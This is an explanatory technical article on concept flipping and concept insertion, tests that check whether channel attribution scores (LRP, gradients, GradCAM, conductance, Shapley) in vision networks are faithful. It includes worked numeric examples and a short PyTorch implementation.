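# Concept Flipping and Concept Insertion: Testing Whether Channel Attributions in Vision Networks Are Faithful

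## Why channel attributions need a test, and where the test came from

Concept flipping and concept insertion test explanations that score every channel in a layer of an image-recognition network for its share in one prediction. Concept flipping switches off the channels one after another, starting with the highest-scored, and tracks how the output falls. Concept insertion starts with the whole layer switched off and brings the channels back in the same order. If the scores are right, the output should drop early in the first test and recover early in the second. Both tests are adapted from older ones that did the same with pixels.

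### Channels and concepts

Most of these networks are convolutional. A convolutional layer has a set of small learned filters, each of which slides over the layer's input and computes one number at every position. The resulting grid of numbers is a channel (also called a "unit", "filter" or "neuron" in some papers), and the number at a given position is the channel's activation there. VGG-16, an older classifier often used in this literature, has thirteen convolutional layers, the last of which has 512 channels. The network outputs one raw score per class, called a logit, and a final step converts the logits into probabilities. A detector produces class scores for every box it draws around an object, and a segmentation network produces them for every pixel.

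The word "concept" is used because many channels respond to something a person can name. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a VGG-16 trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. For each channel, they marked the places where its activation was in its top 1 per cent and compared them with masks for 1,825 objects, parts, materials and colours. Channels in the last convolutional layer matched 51 classes of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Channel 150 responded to aeroplanes, although "airplane" was not one of the training labels. A simple threshold on that channel separated aeroplane pictures from others in a different data set with 85.6 per cent balanced accuracy.

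The matches are loose. Bau and colleagues measured them by intersection over union, the area that channel and mask both cover divided by the area that either covers. Channel 150 reached 9.0 per cent, and the cut-off for listing a match was 4 per cent.

In these tests, though, a concept is whatever a channel responds to, so the channel does not need a good name. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, treat each channel as a separate concept because this gives the finest-grained explanation. They note that other researchers look for concepts in directions that span many channels.

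### Active but unused

Even a perfect match between a channel and a concept would not show whether the network used the channel for a particular prediction. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that matching channels to concepts does not reveal whether removing the channel would affect how the network handles the concept.

Dreyer and colleagues use a photograph of a horse and its rider at a hurdle to illustrate the gap between a channel's activation and its contribution to a prediction. If we rank channels by activation to explain why the network labelled certain pixels "horse", channels for the rider can rank highest simply because there is a rider in the picture. But a channel that responds to vertical bars, and so to the hurdle, does contribute to the "horse" label.

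This is unsurprising given how a network computes its output. A unit in the next layer adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a learned weight, so a large activation times a weight near zero adds almost nothing, and two large contributions of opposite sign can cancel. Whatever remains may raise the logit for "person" without changing the one for "horse".

An attribution method gives each channel a number, its attribution or relevance score, meant to measure how much the channel contributed to one chosen output for one input. A channel can score high for the horse and near zero for the rider in the same photograph. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) describe four channels of a VGG-16 that all respond to buttons and keys. For a picture of a remote control, two channels for round buttons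 got positive scores and a channel for keyboard layouts got a negative one. The fourth, channel 446, was active but got no relevance. It mattered for a different class, "typewriter keyboard".

This result comes from one scoring method, and a different method might have scored channel 446 differently. It therefore doesn't show that the network ignored the channel, which can only be established by testing the network itself.

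### Why a convincing explanation is not enough

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour on a particular input. Channel scores are faithful if the high-scored channels are the ones the model used.

Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They wrote about language systems, but the distinction also applies to vision networks. For example, most people would be persuaded by a list of channels for manes, hooves and saddles as an explanation of "horse", while a list with "vertical bar" near the top would look like a mistake. But the second list may be the faithful one if the network has learned that horses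 tend to appear near hurdles.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) gives direct evidence that looking at explanations is a bad way to check them. It compared heatmaps of the pixels important to a trained classifier with the output of an edge detector, which uses nothing from the model. Some of the heatmaps looked strikingly similar to that output. The methods whose heatmaps were most similar also produced much the same heatmaps for an untrained network with random weights, so most of what made those heatmaps look sensible did not come from the model.

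There is no ground truth to check explanations against. For pixels, researchers have often used boxes or outlines that people drew around the object as a substitute. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, object that a network may recognise a car partly by the road under it, in which case a heatmap that correctly marks the road scores worse because the road is outside the box. Channels lack even this flawed substitute, since nobody can say in advance which of 512 channels a network should have used.

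What remains is to intervene. Change the parts that the explanation ranks highest, run the network again, and see whether the output moves.

### Flipping pixels

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced this check, under the name pixel flipping, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They also introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in that paper, and they wanted to test whether its pixel scores were meaningful. They used handwritten digits, with pixel values from −1 for white to 1 for black, and a network that classified 99.2 per cent of them correctly. To flip a pixel, they multiplied its value by −1, which swapped black and white. They flipped the pixels in order from the highest score to the lowest, 1 per cent of the image at a time, and recorded the network's prediction after each step.

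The prediction for the true digit fell fast, and another digit eventually overtook it. When they began with the pixels whose scores were closest to zero, it fell much more slowly. They also plotted the results for a random order. The argument depends on comparing the orders, because flipping enough pixels will ruin any image.

One variant of the experiment also shows a problem with judging attributions by how well they match an object's outline. Bach and colleagues flipped only high-scored pixels that were not part of the digit's strokes. The prediction still fell quickly, and threes turned into eights. The network had learned that the blank space at the left of a 3 is evidence that it is not an 8. A comparison with the digit's outline would have counted those pixels as errors.

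The paper acknowledges that digits are a favourable case. Nearly every pixel is either black or white, so flipping one reverses it. Pixels in a photograph have no such natural opposite. The paper gives the example of a grey box, which hides a flower well enough but does little to hide a grey road or a koala's fur.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, a preprint that became a journal article in 2017, turned the check into a general procedure for photographs. They treated a heatmap as an ordering of locations r₁, r₂, and so on, with the most relevant first. Starting from the image x₀, each step produces a new image xₖ = g(xₖ₋₁, rₖ), where g is any operation that destroys the information at one location. They overwrote a block of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, reasoning that a region matters if replacing it in arbitrary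 ways lowers the score. They did this for the first 100 blocks, about 16 per cent of the image, and repeated it ten times to even out the randomness. They then averaged the drop in score, f(x₀) − f(xₖ), over all steps and 5,040 images to get one number per heatmap method, the area over the perturbation curve, where larger is better.

Samek and colleagues also ran a random ordering as a baseline. Heatmaps built from the network's gradient did worse than random on one of the three data sets. They attributed this to the images, which differed from those the network had trained on. Whatever the cause, the result shows that the test can contradict what people already believe about a well-known method.

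Petsiuk and colleagues added the reverse direction three years later. Their deletion metric works like Samek's procedure, but it tracks the class probability and reports the area under the curve, so lower is better. Their insertion metric starts with an image stripped of its detail, restores the pixels from most to least important, and measures how fast the probability rises, so higher is better.

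Insertion and deletion can disagree, even though each looks like the reverse of the other. If either of two patches in an image is enough for the network to recognise the class, restoring one patch brings the probability straight back up, but deleting it has no effect while the other remains. Shanklin and colleagues prove a version of this for two measures used on text, one of which deletes the words that an explanation selects while the other keeps only those words. In some cases the two measures rank the same two explanations in opposite order, so a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the other.

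Petsiuk and colleagues also had to decide what to put in place of a removed pixel. If pixels are restored onto a plain canvas, an oval restored region may lead the classifier to predict a balloon. They therefore started insertion from a blurred copy of the image, which has no sharp edges to mislead the network, and noted that this raised the scores of every method they compared. For deletion they kept a constant fill, because a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. The difficulty remains, and *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) cites several studies in which changing the patch size or the fill significantly altered the outcome.

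The pixel tests are still used. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, a 2020 paper by Petsiuk and other colleagues, extended deletion and insertion to object detectors. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) runs pixel flipping on the class logit, replacing 112 pixels per step with the image mean.

### From pixels to channels

The same recipe works on anything that one can score, rank and switch off, and a channel qualifies. Some things change on the way.

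A layer has far fewer channels than an image has pixels. A 224 by 224 image, the usual input for VGG-16, has 50,176 pixels, which is why people remove them in blocks or batches. A layer with 512 channels is small enough to go through one channel at a time.

Setting a channel to zero also leaves the image intact, with no grey squares or stray ovals, because it removes one kind of feature from every position at once. The later layers may still receive a combination of activations that no real image would produce, so the problem that fills cause in the image can recur inside the network. The drawback is that a channel's score doesn't show where in the image the evidence was.

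Each layer also has its own test. An image has one set of pixels, but VGG-16 has thirteen sets of channels, each with its own ranking and curve. Scores that do well on the test in a late layer may do badly in an early one.

Earlier studies had already switched off channels. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) removed single units and found that overall accuracy hardly fell, though accuracy on a few classes fell a good deal. Bau and colleagues removed units in groups. In their scene classifier, zeroing the 20 channels most important for "ski resort" cut accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4 to 53.5 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Keeping only those 20 and zeroing the other 492 left accuracy at 77.7 per cent. These are essentially deletion and insertion tests. But the ranking came from removing each channel in turn and measuring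 the damage across many training images, so the experiment showed how few channels a class depends on and did not test any attribution method's scores for a single image.

Achtibat and colleagues came closer. They took a photograph of a safe with a watermark across it and used their scores to identify a group of channels that responded to the lettering. They set the 20 most relevant of these channels to zero, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence in its four leading classes. The watermark helped the network, but the network still predicted "safe" without it. However, they checked only one image and did not compare scoring methods.

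Dreyer and colleagues turned this into a general test in their November 2022 preprint and named its two versions concept flipping and concept insertion. They give each channel in a layer a single score for one predicted object by summing its scores over all positions. In concept flipping, they set the channels to zero from the highest score down, run the model again after each removal, and measure the change in output. For a detector, this is the change in the class logit of the chosen box, and for a segmentation network it is the mean change in the logits of the object's mask. In concept insertion, they start with every channel at zero and restore the original activations in the same order. If the scores are faithful, the output should fall steeply during flipping and rise steeply during insertion.

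Dreyer and colleagues kept both names and both procedures in the version they published at a computer-vision workshop in 2023. They credit Bach and colleagues with the idea behind flipping and present insertion as flipping run backwards. They do not cite the 2018 paper that introduced insertion for pixels, but they do cite the later paper by Petsiuk on object detectors.

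## How channels are scored and ranked

Both tests remove or restore channels in an order set by the channels' scores. Some scoring methods need only one forward and one backward pass through the network. Others run it hundreds or thousands of times, with altered images or missing channels. All of them give each channel one number for one chosen output f.

### Activations and gradients

Let aₚ be a channel's activation at position p. The gradient there, gₚ = ∂f/∂aₚ, is the rate at which f changes when that activation changes slightly. Four scores follow directly from these values:

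- activation: Σₚ aₚ, or the largest aₚ
- gradient: Σₚ gₚ
- gradient times activation: Σₚ aₚgₚ
- channel-level GradCAM: ḡ · Σₚ aₚ, where ḡ is the mean of gₚ over all positions

The activation score doesn't involve f, so it ranks the channels in the same order whether we ask about the horse or the rider. Its sign isn't useful either, because most convolutional layers end in a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so their activations are never negative. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, point out that a ReLU unit can still lower the output, depending on the weights that follow it.

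The gradient depends on f, but it measures sensitivity, not contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with two investments whose total value after ten years is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, whatever the amounts invested. If someone invests 10,000 in the first and 100 in the second, the first accounts for 10,500 of the final capital and the second for only 1,000. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives these figures, and gradient times activation applies the same calculation inside the network.

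GradCAM began as a heatmap method. *Seg XRes CAM* (2023) describes it as propagating gradients back only to an intermediate layer. GradCAM averages each channel's gradient over all positions and multiplies the channel's whole activation map by that average. The heatmap is the sum of these weighted maps across channels. A single channel's score is the sum of the values in its own weighted map.

A made-up layer with five channels and two positions shows how much the four scores can differ. Here f is the sum of each activation times its gradient, which is 6.

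| Channel | Activations | Gradients | Activation score | Gradient score | Gradient times activation | GradCAM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 4 | 0, 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3, 0 | 2, 0 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 0, 5 | 1, 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| D | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 2, 2 | 2, −2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B is the only channel whose removal changes the output. Ranking by activation puts A first, although f doesn't depend on A. Ranking by gradient puts D first, although D is already zero, so switching it off does nothing. This can happen when we take the gradient after the ReLU, because the gradient before the ReLU is zero wherever the unit is inactive. Gradient times activation scores every channel correctly, but only because f is linear in this example.

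GradCAM also puts B first, but it gives C almost as high a score. C is active at the second position while f depends on it only at the first, and the averaging loses that distinction. This can easily happen in a detector, because the class score of one box may depend on a small part of the image while the same channel is active all over it. Dreyer and colleagues found that a channel for giraffe skin was active on every giraffe in the picture. When they measured how much of a channel's evidence lay outside the detected object, GradCAM overestimated it. They attributed this to GradCAM being, in effect, a rescaling of the activations.

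Summing over positions can hide a channel's effects. Channel E adds 4 to the output at one position and subtracts 4 at the other, so its score is zero, the same as for a channel that does nothing. Zero is the correct score for concept flipping, because the test removes the channel everywhere at once and the two effects cancel. But it is a misleading description of what the network did. A channel for vertical bars might support "horse" at the hurdle and count against it at a fence in the background, and a score of zero would show neither effect. Summing absolute values would give E a score of 8, which reveals the activity but would put E at the top of the flipping order even though removing it has no effect.

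### Dividing up the output with LRP

LRP starts from the output score and divides it among the units that produced it. It then divides each unit's share, called its relevance, among the units in the layer below, and continues down to the pixels. Suppose unit i has activation aᵢ and feeds unit j through the weight wᵢⱼ. Its contribution to j is zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ, and the contributions from all units feeding j, plus j's bias (a learned constant), add up to zⱼ. The basic rule gives unit i the fraction zᵢⱼ/zⱼ of j's relevance Rⱼ. Unit i's relevance Rᵢ is the sum of what it receives from all the units it feeds.

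The backward pass computes relevance scores for every intermediate layer, so the only extra computation needed for channel scores is a sum over positions, as Achtibat and colleagues note.

The division can amplify relevance when large contributions nearly cancel. Suppose unit j has a relevance of 1, no bias, and two inputs that contribute +5 and −4. The total zⱼ is then 1, and the basic rule passes on relevances of 5 and −4. In a deep network this can happen at layer after layer, which makes the scores noisy. The three rules that Dreyer and colleagues compare handle this problem differently. In the formulas, z⁺ means z if it is positive and zero otherwise.

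| Rule | Fraction of Rⱼ that goes to unit i | Result for +5 and −4 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-epsilon | zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) | 5 and −4, for a tiny ε |
| LRP-gamma | (zᵢⱼ + γzᵢⱼ⁺) / (zⱼ + γΣᵢzᵢⱼ⁺) | 2.78 and −1.78, for γ = 0.25 |
| LRP-z-plus | zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σᵢzᵢⱼ⁺ | 1 and 0 |

The ε in the first rule keeps the denominator away from zero. It is usually very small (10⁻⁶ by default in the software that Dreyer and colleagues used), so it does little to reduce the noise. The gamma rule gives extra weight to positive contributions, with a default γ of 0.25. As γ grows, the rule approaches the z-plus rule, which ignores negative contributions. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) describes this convergence as a known property. If the starting relevance is positive, no channel can score below zero under the z-plus rule, so its scores are stable but contain no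 evidence against the class.

The gamma rule's denominator can be zero when zⱼ is negative. For example, if the contributions are +4 and −5 and γ is 0.25, then zⱼ is −1, γ times the positive part is 1, and the two sum to zero. Dreyer and colleagues therefore use a version that boosts negative contributions when zⱼ is negative.

Many networks also need preparation before the rules are applied. Dreyer and colleagues, for example, merge batch normalisation, a rescaling step, into the neighbouring convolution. Unusual layers need their own rules. Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, applied LRP to PIDNet, a segmentation network in which one branch acts as a gate that multiplies the signal from another. They assign all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate, reasoning that the gate only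 modulates the signal. A channel that affects the output only through a gate therefore always scores zero, however much removing it would change the output. Their flipping tests avoid this problem in PIDNet because they cover only the last four convolutional layers, which come after the branches have merged.

### Why LRP-epsilon resembles gradient times activation

In a network whose only non-linear functions are ReLUs, LRP-epsilon with ε = 0 gives exactly the same scores as gradient times activation. The proof works backwards from the output. There, the relevance is f, and the gradient of f with respect to itself is 1, so the two scores agree. Now suppose they agree in some layer, so that every unit j has Rⱼ = aⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ. The LRP rule gives a unit i in the layer below

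Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · aⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ.

A ReLU either passes its input on unchanged, so aⱼ = zⱼ and the two cancel, or outputs zero, so aⱼ = 0 and the term drops out. This leaves aᵢ multiplied by the sum of wᵢⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ over the active units. By the chain rule, that sum is ∂f/∂aᵢ, so Rᵢ = aᵢ · ∂f/∂aᵢ and the scores agree in the lower layer too.

A small positive ε multiplies each term by |zⱼ|/(|zⱼ| + ε). If ε = 10⁻⁶ and the total zⱼ is 0.01, each term shrinks by about one part in ten thousand.

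The cancellation requires zⱼ to include the bias. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the bias then absorbs some of the relevance. As a result, the scores in a layer sum exactly to the output only if all biases are zero. They suggest setting the biases to zero to check whether an LRP implementation is correct.

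GradCAM gives the same scores as the other two methods when a classifier averages each channel of the last convolutional layer over all positions and then applies a single linear layer, as many classifiers do. Each channel's gradient is then the same at every position, so GradCAM's averaging changes nothing. It is therefore unsurprising that the three methods often perform alike in flipping tests, and their agreement there isn't independent confirmation. The proof doesn't cover the bare gradient, which Dreyer and colleagues used in their comparison under the name "gradient".

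The two methods no longer match for non-linear functions other than ReLU. Ancona and colleagues show that LRP-epsilon always equals the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio of output to input replaces the slope of each non-linear function. For a ReLU, the ratio and the slope are equal. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its input is zero, so its ratio becomes very large near zero, and in their experiments LRP-epsilon no longer gave meaningful scores. The problem is milder for SiLU, a smooth function common in newer detectors. Its ratio stays between 0 and 1 but differs from its slope, so the two methods can rank channels differently.

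### Choosing the output to explain

For a classifier, f is normally the logit of one class. LRP starts by setting the relevance of that class to its logit and the relevance of all other classes to zero. The gradient methods differentiate the same logit.

For an object detector, Dreyer and colleagues start from the class score of one chosen box and set everything else to zero. Two horses in the same photograph therefore get separate channel rankings. The box's coordinates are not used, so a channel that helps place the box without affecting its class score would get no credit.

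Segmentation requires more choices because every pixel has its own logits. Dreyer and colleagues explain the predicted mask, which consists of the pixels where the chosen class has the highest logit. They can also restrict the explanation to part of the mask, such as the wheels of a bus. In the 2022 preprint of their paper, every pixel in the mask starts with a relevance of 1, while in the published version it starts with its own logit.

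Starting from logits and starting from ones can give very different scores. Let fₖ be the class logit at output pixel k. By the argument for LRP-epsilon above, starting from logits gives unit i the score Σₖ aᵢ · ∂fₖ/∂aᵢ, which is gradient times activation for the sum of the mask's logits. This fits the flipping test, which tracks the mean of the same logits. Starting from ones divides each term by fₖ, so for the same contribution, a pixel with a logit of 0.1 counts a hundred times as much as one with a logit of 10. The winning logit can also be negative if those of all other classes are lower still, and dividing by it flips the sign of the contribution.

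The reported numbers only partly fit this. Dreyer and colleagues measured how much channel scores vary among predictions of the same class. For LRP-epsilon on a UNet trained on street scenes, this variation fell from 1.12 per cent in the preprint to 0.84 per cent in the published version. On DeepLabV3+, another segmentation network, it was 0.65 per cent in both. Other details may have changed between the versions, so we can't attribute the fall to the starting relevance alone.

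### Scores that take many runs

The most direct way to score a channel is to remove it and measure the drop in the output, f(x) − f(x without the channel). Ancona and colleagues do this for input features and show that the drop equals the feature's value times its average gradient as the value rises from zero to its actual level. The same holds for a channel if we scale all its positions together. Gradient times activation uses only the gradient at the actual level, so it estimates the drop from a single point. Computing the drop exactly takes one run per channel, or 512 runs for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16.

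Like pixel deletion, though, this score misses parts that can stand in for each other. Suppose two channels each have the value 1, and the output is their sum, capped at 1. Removing either one alone leaves the output at 1, so both get a score of zero. The gradient is zero too, because a small change in either channel doesn't change the output.

Conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced, deals with this by looking at the whole path to the final output. It starts from a baseline x′, usually a black image, and fades in the real image x in small steps. At each step it measures how much the unit changes and how sensitive the output is to it at that moment. For a unit with activation y, the score is

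∫₀¹ (∂f/∂y) · (dy/dα) dα,

where α is the fraction of the image faded in so far. This is a shorter way of writing their formula, which sums the effect over pixels. A channel's conductance is the sum over its positions, and all the conductances in a layer add up to f(x) − f(x′). If both channels in the capped example rise from 0 to 1 at the same rate, the output reaches its cap halfway through, and each channel gets a conductance of 0.5.

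Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an Inception network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each of 100 images, they switched off, one at a time, the ten filters (channels) with the highest conductance and recorded the drop in the top class's logit. The correlation between conductance and this drop was 0.79. The same procedure gave correlations of 0.92 for gradient times activation, 0.07 for activation, and 0.49 for internal influence, an earlier measure that averages the gradient as the image fades in.

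Gradient times activation did better than conductance, which takes more computation. The paper says that the comparison favours gradient times activation because removing a single filter is close to measuring a gradient. That is fair, but it also means that this check can't establish conductance's supposed advantage, which concerns filters that overlap. The very low figure for activation is harder to attribute to this bias.

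They also removed filters cumulatively, and it took an average of 3.7 of the network's 5,484 filters to change the predicted label. Only three of the 100 images needed more than ten. When they removed the top ten filters by internal influence, the label changed for only five images. They don't report the same figure for gradient times activation, which would have been the more informative comparison.

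Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, take interactions between filters into account explicitly. They borrow the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings fairly among the players. Here the players are filters and V(S) is the network's performance when only the filters in the set S are working. The score of filter i is

φᵢ = average over all orderings of [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)],

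where S contains the filters that come before i in the ordering. In the capped example each channel adds 1 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so each again gets 0.5.

There are too many orderings to evaluate them all, so Ghorbani and Zou sample them at random. They stop following an ordering once so many filters are missing that the network no longer works. They also concentrate the sampling on filters that might belong among the top 100. Each of these two shortcuts makes the method about ten times faster, but in a face classifier with 2,976 filters, most filters still required thousands of samples.

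One study scored all 17,216 filters of an Inception-v3 network by their contribution to its overall accuracy on ImageNet. It removed a filter by fixing the filter's output at its mean. Removing the top 10 filters cut accuracy from 74 to 38 per cent, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8 per cent, whereas removing 20 random filters made no difference. This test is partly circular as a check on the scores, because the scores were computed using the same kind of removal.

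### From scores to an order

Scores can be negative, so channels must be ranked by either signed or absolute value. If three channels score +3, 0 and −4, ranking by signed value means they are removed in that order. Ranking by absolute value means the −4 channel is removed first, which raises the output by 4 if that score is correct.

Dreyer and colleagues rank channels in descending order of signed attribution. This order suits a test that looks for a steep fall, and it puts the strongest negative channels last, behind those that do nothing. Ranking by absolute value shows which channels affect the output most in either direction. Dreyer and colleagues use absolute values when they count how many channels make up 80 per cent of the total attribution. Ancona and colleagues leave out saliency maps because these use the absolute gradient, which hides whether the evidence is positive or negative.

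Activations after a ReLU and z-plus scores with a positive starting value require no decision about how to rank negative scores, because neither can be negative. A channel that lowers the logit can therefore appear anywhere in an activation ranking, and in a z-plus ranking it may appear among the channels that have no effect.

The other decision is whether to rank channels for each image or once for a whole data set. Achtibat and colleagues rank them separately for each prediction, as a test of individual explanations requires. Ghorbani and Zou apply Neuron Shapley to accuracy, which gives one ranking for the network. Their formula would also work for a single image, with V as the performance on that image, but the sampling would have to be repeated for each image.

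Dhamdhere and colleagues averaged each filter's scores over images from the same class, then trained small classifiers to sort images into five classes using only the top-ranked filters. With five filters, average accuracy was 69 per cent for conductance, 57 for gradient times activation and 47 for activation. With 20 filters, it was 88 per cent for conductance, 84 for gradient times activation and 60 for activation. This shows that the chosen filters carry information about the class, but not that the original network relies on them in a particular image.

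An average can also fit many of the images poorly. Heydari and colleagues computed a list of channel relevances for every car that a detector found in drone footage of floods, then grouped similar lists. The four groups were white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry vehicles. The blurry vehicles made up 11 per cent of the training examples, and their average list was almost the opposite of the overall average for cars, with a cosine similarity of −0.98 (−1 means exactly opposite). If we flipped channels for a blurry car in the order of the overall average, we would probably start with the wrong ones.

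## How to run concept flipping and concept insertion

Once the channels are ranked, both tests are a short loop over them. Between runs, we change only which channels are on, and we track the score of the same box or mask throughout.

### The procedure

1. Choose a layer, an image and one prediction, such as a class, a detected box or a segmented object.
2. Run the network with every channel on and record the output f. This is the logit of the chosen class, or its mean over the mask. Save the class and the box or mask.
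3. Score all n channels of the layer for that output, summing each channel's scores over its positions.
4. Sort the channels from the highest score to the lowest, and keep this order from here on.
5. Set the first channel to zero at every position, run the layers above it again and record f.
6. Leave that channel off, switch off the next one, and continue until the whole layer is off. The n + 1 recorded outputs form the flipping curve.
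7. For insertion, start with the whole layer off and record f. Then give the channels their original activations back, one at a time and in the same order, and record f after each.
8. Repeat all of this for other predictions. Express each curve as a change from its starting value, then average the curves.

*Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) defines the pixel version the same way, with a single sort at the start. The averaging in step 8 is optional. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review, notes that a flipping curve can describe a single example, or the explanation method as a whole when averaged over a data set.

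In the neural network library PyTorch, a forward hook can do the switching. PyTorch calls this function each time after a module (here, the chosen layer) computes its output. If the hook returns a value, that value replaces the output. The code below runs both tests.

```python
def run(keep):                      # keep: a 1 or a 0 for each channel
    def hook(module, inputs, output):
        return output * keep.view(1, -1, 1, 1)
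    handle = layer.register_forward_hook(hook)
    value = f(model(image))         # logit of the saved class, box or mask
    handle.remove()
    return value

order = scores.argsort(descending=True)

keep = torch.ones(n)
flipping = [run(keep)]
for channel in order:
    keep[channel] = 0
    flipping.append(run(keep))

keep = torch.zeros(n)
insertion = [run(keep)]
for channel in order:
    keep[channel] = 1
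    insertion.append(run(keep))
```

The hook receives the original activations in every run because the layers below it never change, so multiplying a channel by 1 restores it exactly. The code runs the whole network each time for simplicity, but storing the layer's activations once and running only the layers above it is faster.

The last insertion value must equal the first flipping value, because every channel is on in both, and the last flipping value must equal the first insertion value. If either pair differs, a hook from an earlier run may still be in place, or the network may still be in training mode, where some layers behave randomly.

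*L-CRP*, the code repository for the paper by Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), includes the models they tested. It contains a tidied version of their code, and they refer readers who want to reproduce the paper's results to the version they submitted to the workshop.

### Where to switch a channel off

The scores and the hook must apply to the same point in the network. Many networks follow a convolution with batch normalisation, which subtracts a stored mean from each channel, rescales the result and adds a learned constant. This step usually turns a zero into another value. Suppose the stored mean is −2, the standard deviation and the learned scale are both 1, and the learned constant is 0. A channel set to zero before the normalisation then comes out as 2 at every position, so it hasn't been removed. Merging the normalisation into the convolution, as Dreyer and colleagues do for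 LRP, avoids this. Otherwise, the hook should go after the normalisation.

Many networks also have shortcuts that carry information past a layer. In a UNet, the later layers receive copies of activations from several early ones, so switching off one layer in the middle may leave much of the output intact. Dreyer and colleagues found that results varied strongly from layer to layer and attributed this to shortcuts. They tested about 20 layers in each network, taking every convolutional layer of the UNet, every second one in DeepLabV3+ and every fourth in the two YOLO detectors.

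Parallel branches are harder to test. Heydari and colleagues left PIDNet's three branches out of their tests because they considered it unclear how to evaluate concepts in parallel layers. Flipping every channel in one branch would leave the other two running. We could put the channels of all three branches into one list and flip them together, but their scores would have to be comparable across branches. LRP's scores might not be, because the gating branch gets no relevance.

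### Keeping the same output

A detector produces a long list of candidate boxes, and a final step discards the weak and overlapping ones. Turning off channels may change which boxes remain. If we took the best remaining "horse" box after each run, we might switch to the second horse in the picture, and the curve would stay high even though the first horse's score had dropped sharply. To avoid this, we save the chosen box's position in the full list and read the class logit from that position in every run.

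The mask in a segmentation network has to stay fixed for a similar reason. Suppose a mask has three pixels with "horse" logits of 5, 4 and 3, and the strongest rival class has a logit of 2 at each pixel. Flipping some channels lowers the horse logits to 3, 1 and 0, so their mean over the original mask falls from 4 to 1.33. But the network now labels only the first pixel "horse", so the mean over a recomputed mask would be 3, which hides most of the drop. If no pixels are still labeled "horse", the recomputed mask is empty and the mean is undefined.

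We also keep tracking the original class after another class has overtaken it. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) point out that tracking only one class can miss a change in the prediction, because removing some pixels might barely affect that class's output but raise another's enough to overtake it. They therefore also count how many features they must remove before the predicted class changes. For a classifier, we can get this count from the same flipping runs if we save all the logits and remove one channel at a time.

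### Four channels, step by step

Take a layer with four channels and a single position. The activations are a = (1, 3, 2, 4), and the rest of the network computes

f = 2a₁ + 3 · max(a₂, a₃) − a₄ = 2 + 9 − 4 = 7.

Channel 1 supports the class and channel 4 counts against it. Channels 2 and 3 are substitutes, because only the larger of the two has an effect. Ordinary layers can compute this maximum, since max(a₂, a₃) equals a₃ + ReLU(a₂ − a₃).

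The gradients are (2, 3, 0, −1). Channel 3 has a gradient of zero because channel 2 is larger, so a small change in channel 3 doesn't affect the maximum. Multiplying each gradient by its activation gives scores of (2, 9, 0, −4), which ranks the channels in the order 2, 1, 3, 4.

Flipping starts at 7 and goes as follows:

- Channel 2 off: the maximum is now channel 3's value of 2, so f = 2 + 6 − 4 = 4.
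- Channel 1 off: f = 0 + 6 − 4 = 2.
- Channel 3 off: only channel 4 is left, so f = −4.
- Channel 4 off: f = 0.

In insertion, the output starts at 0. Restoring channel 2 raises it to 9, and then restoring channel 1 raises it to 11. Restoring channel 3 changes nothing because channel 2 is larger, and restoring channel 4 lowers the output to 7.

We can compare each channel's score with what happened when we switched it off or on:

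| Channel, in order | Score | Drop when flipped | Rise when inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

The scores predict the insertion curve perfectly, but in flipping they are wrong for channels 2 and 3. Removing channel 2 lowers the output by 3 instead of the predicted 9, because channel 3 takes over. Removing channel 3, which had a score of zero, then lowers the output by 6. Each column adds up to 7, so the scores have the right total but the wrong split between the two substitutes.

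The flipping curve falls below its final value and then rises to it, while the insertion curve rises above the intact output of 7 and then falls back to it. A correct signed ranking should produce these shapes when some channels count against the class, because it puts those channels last.

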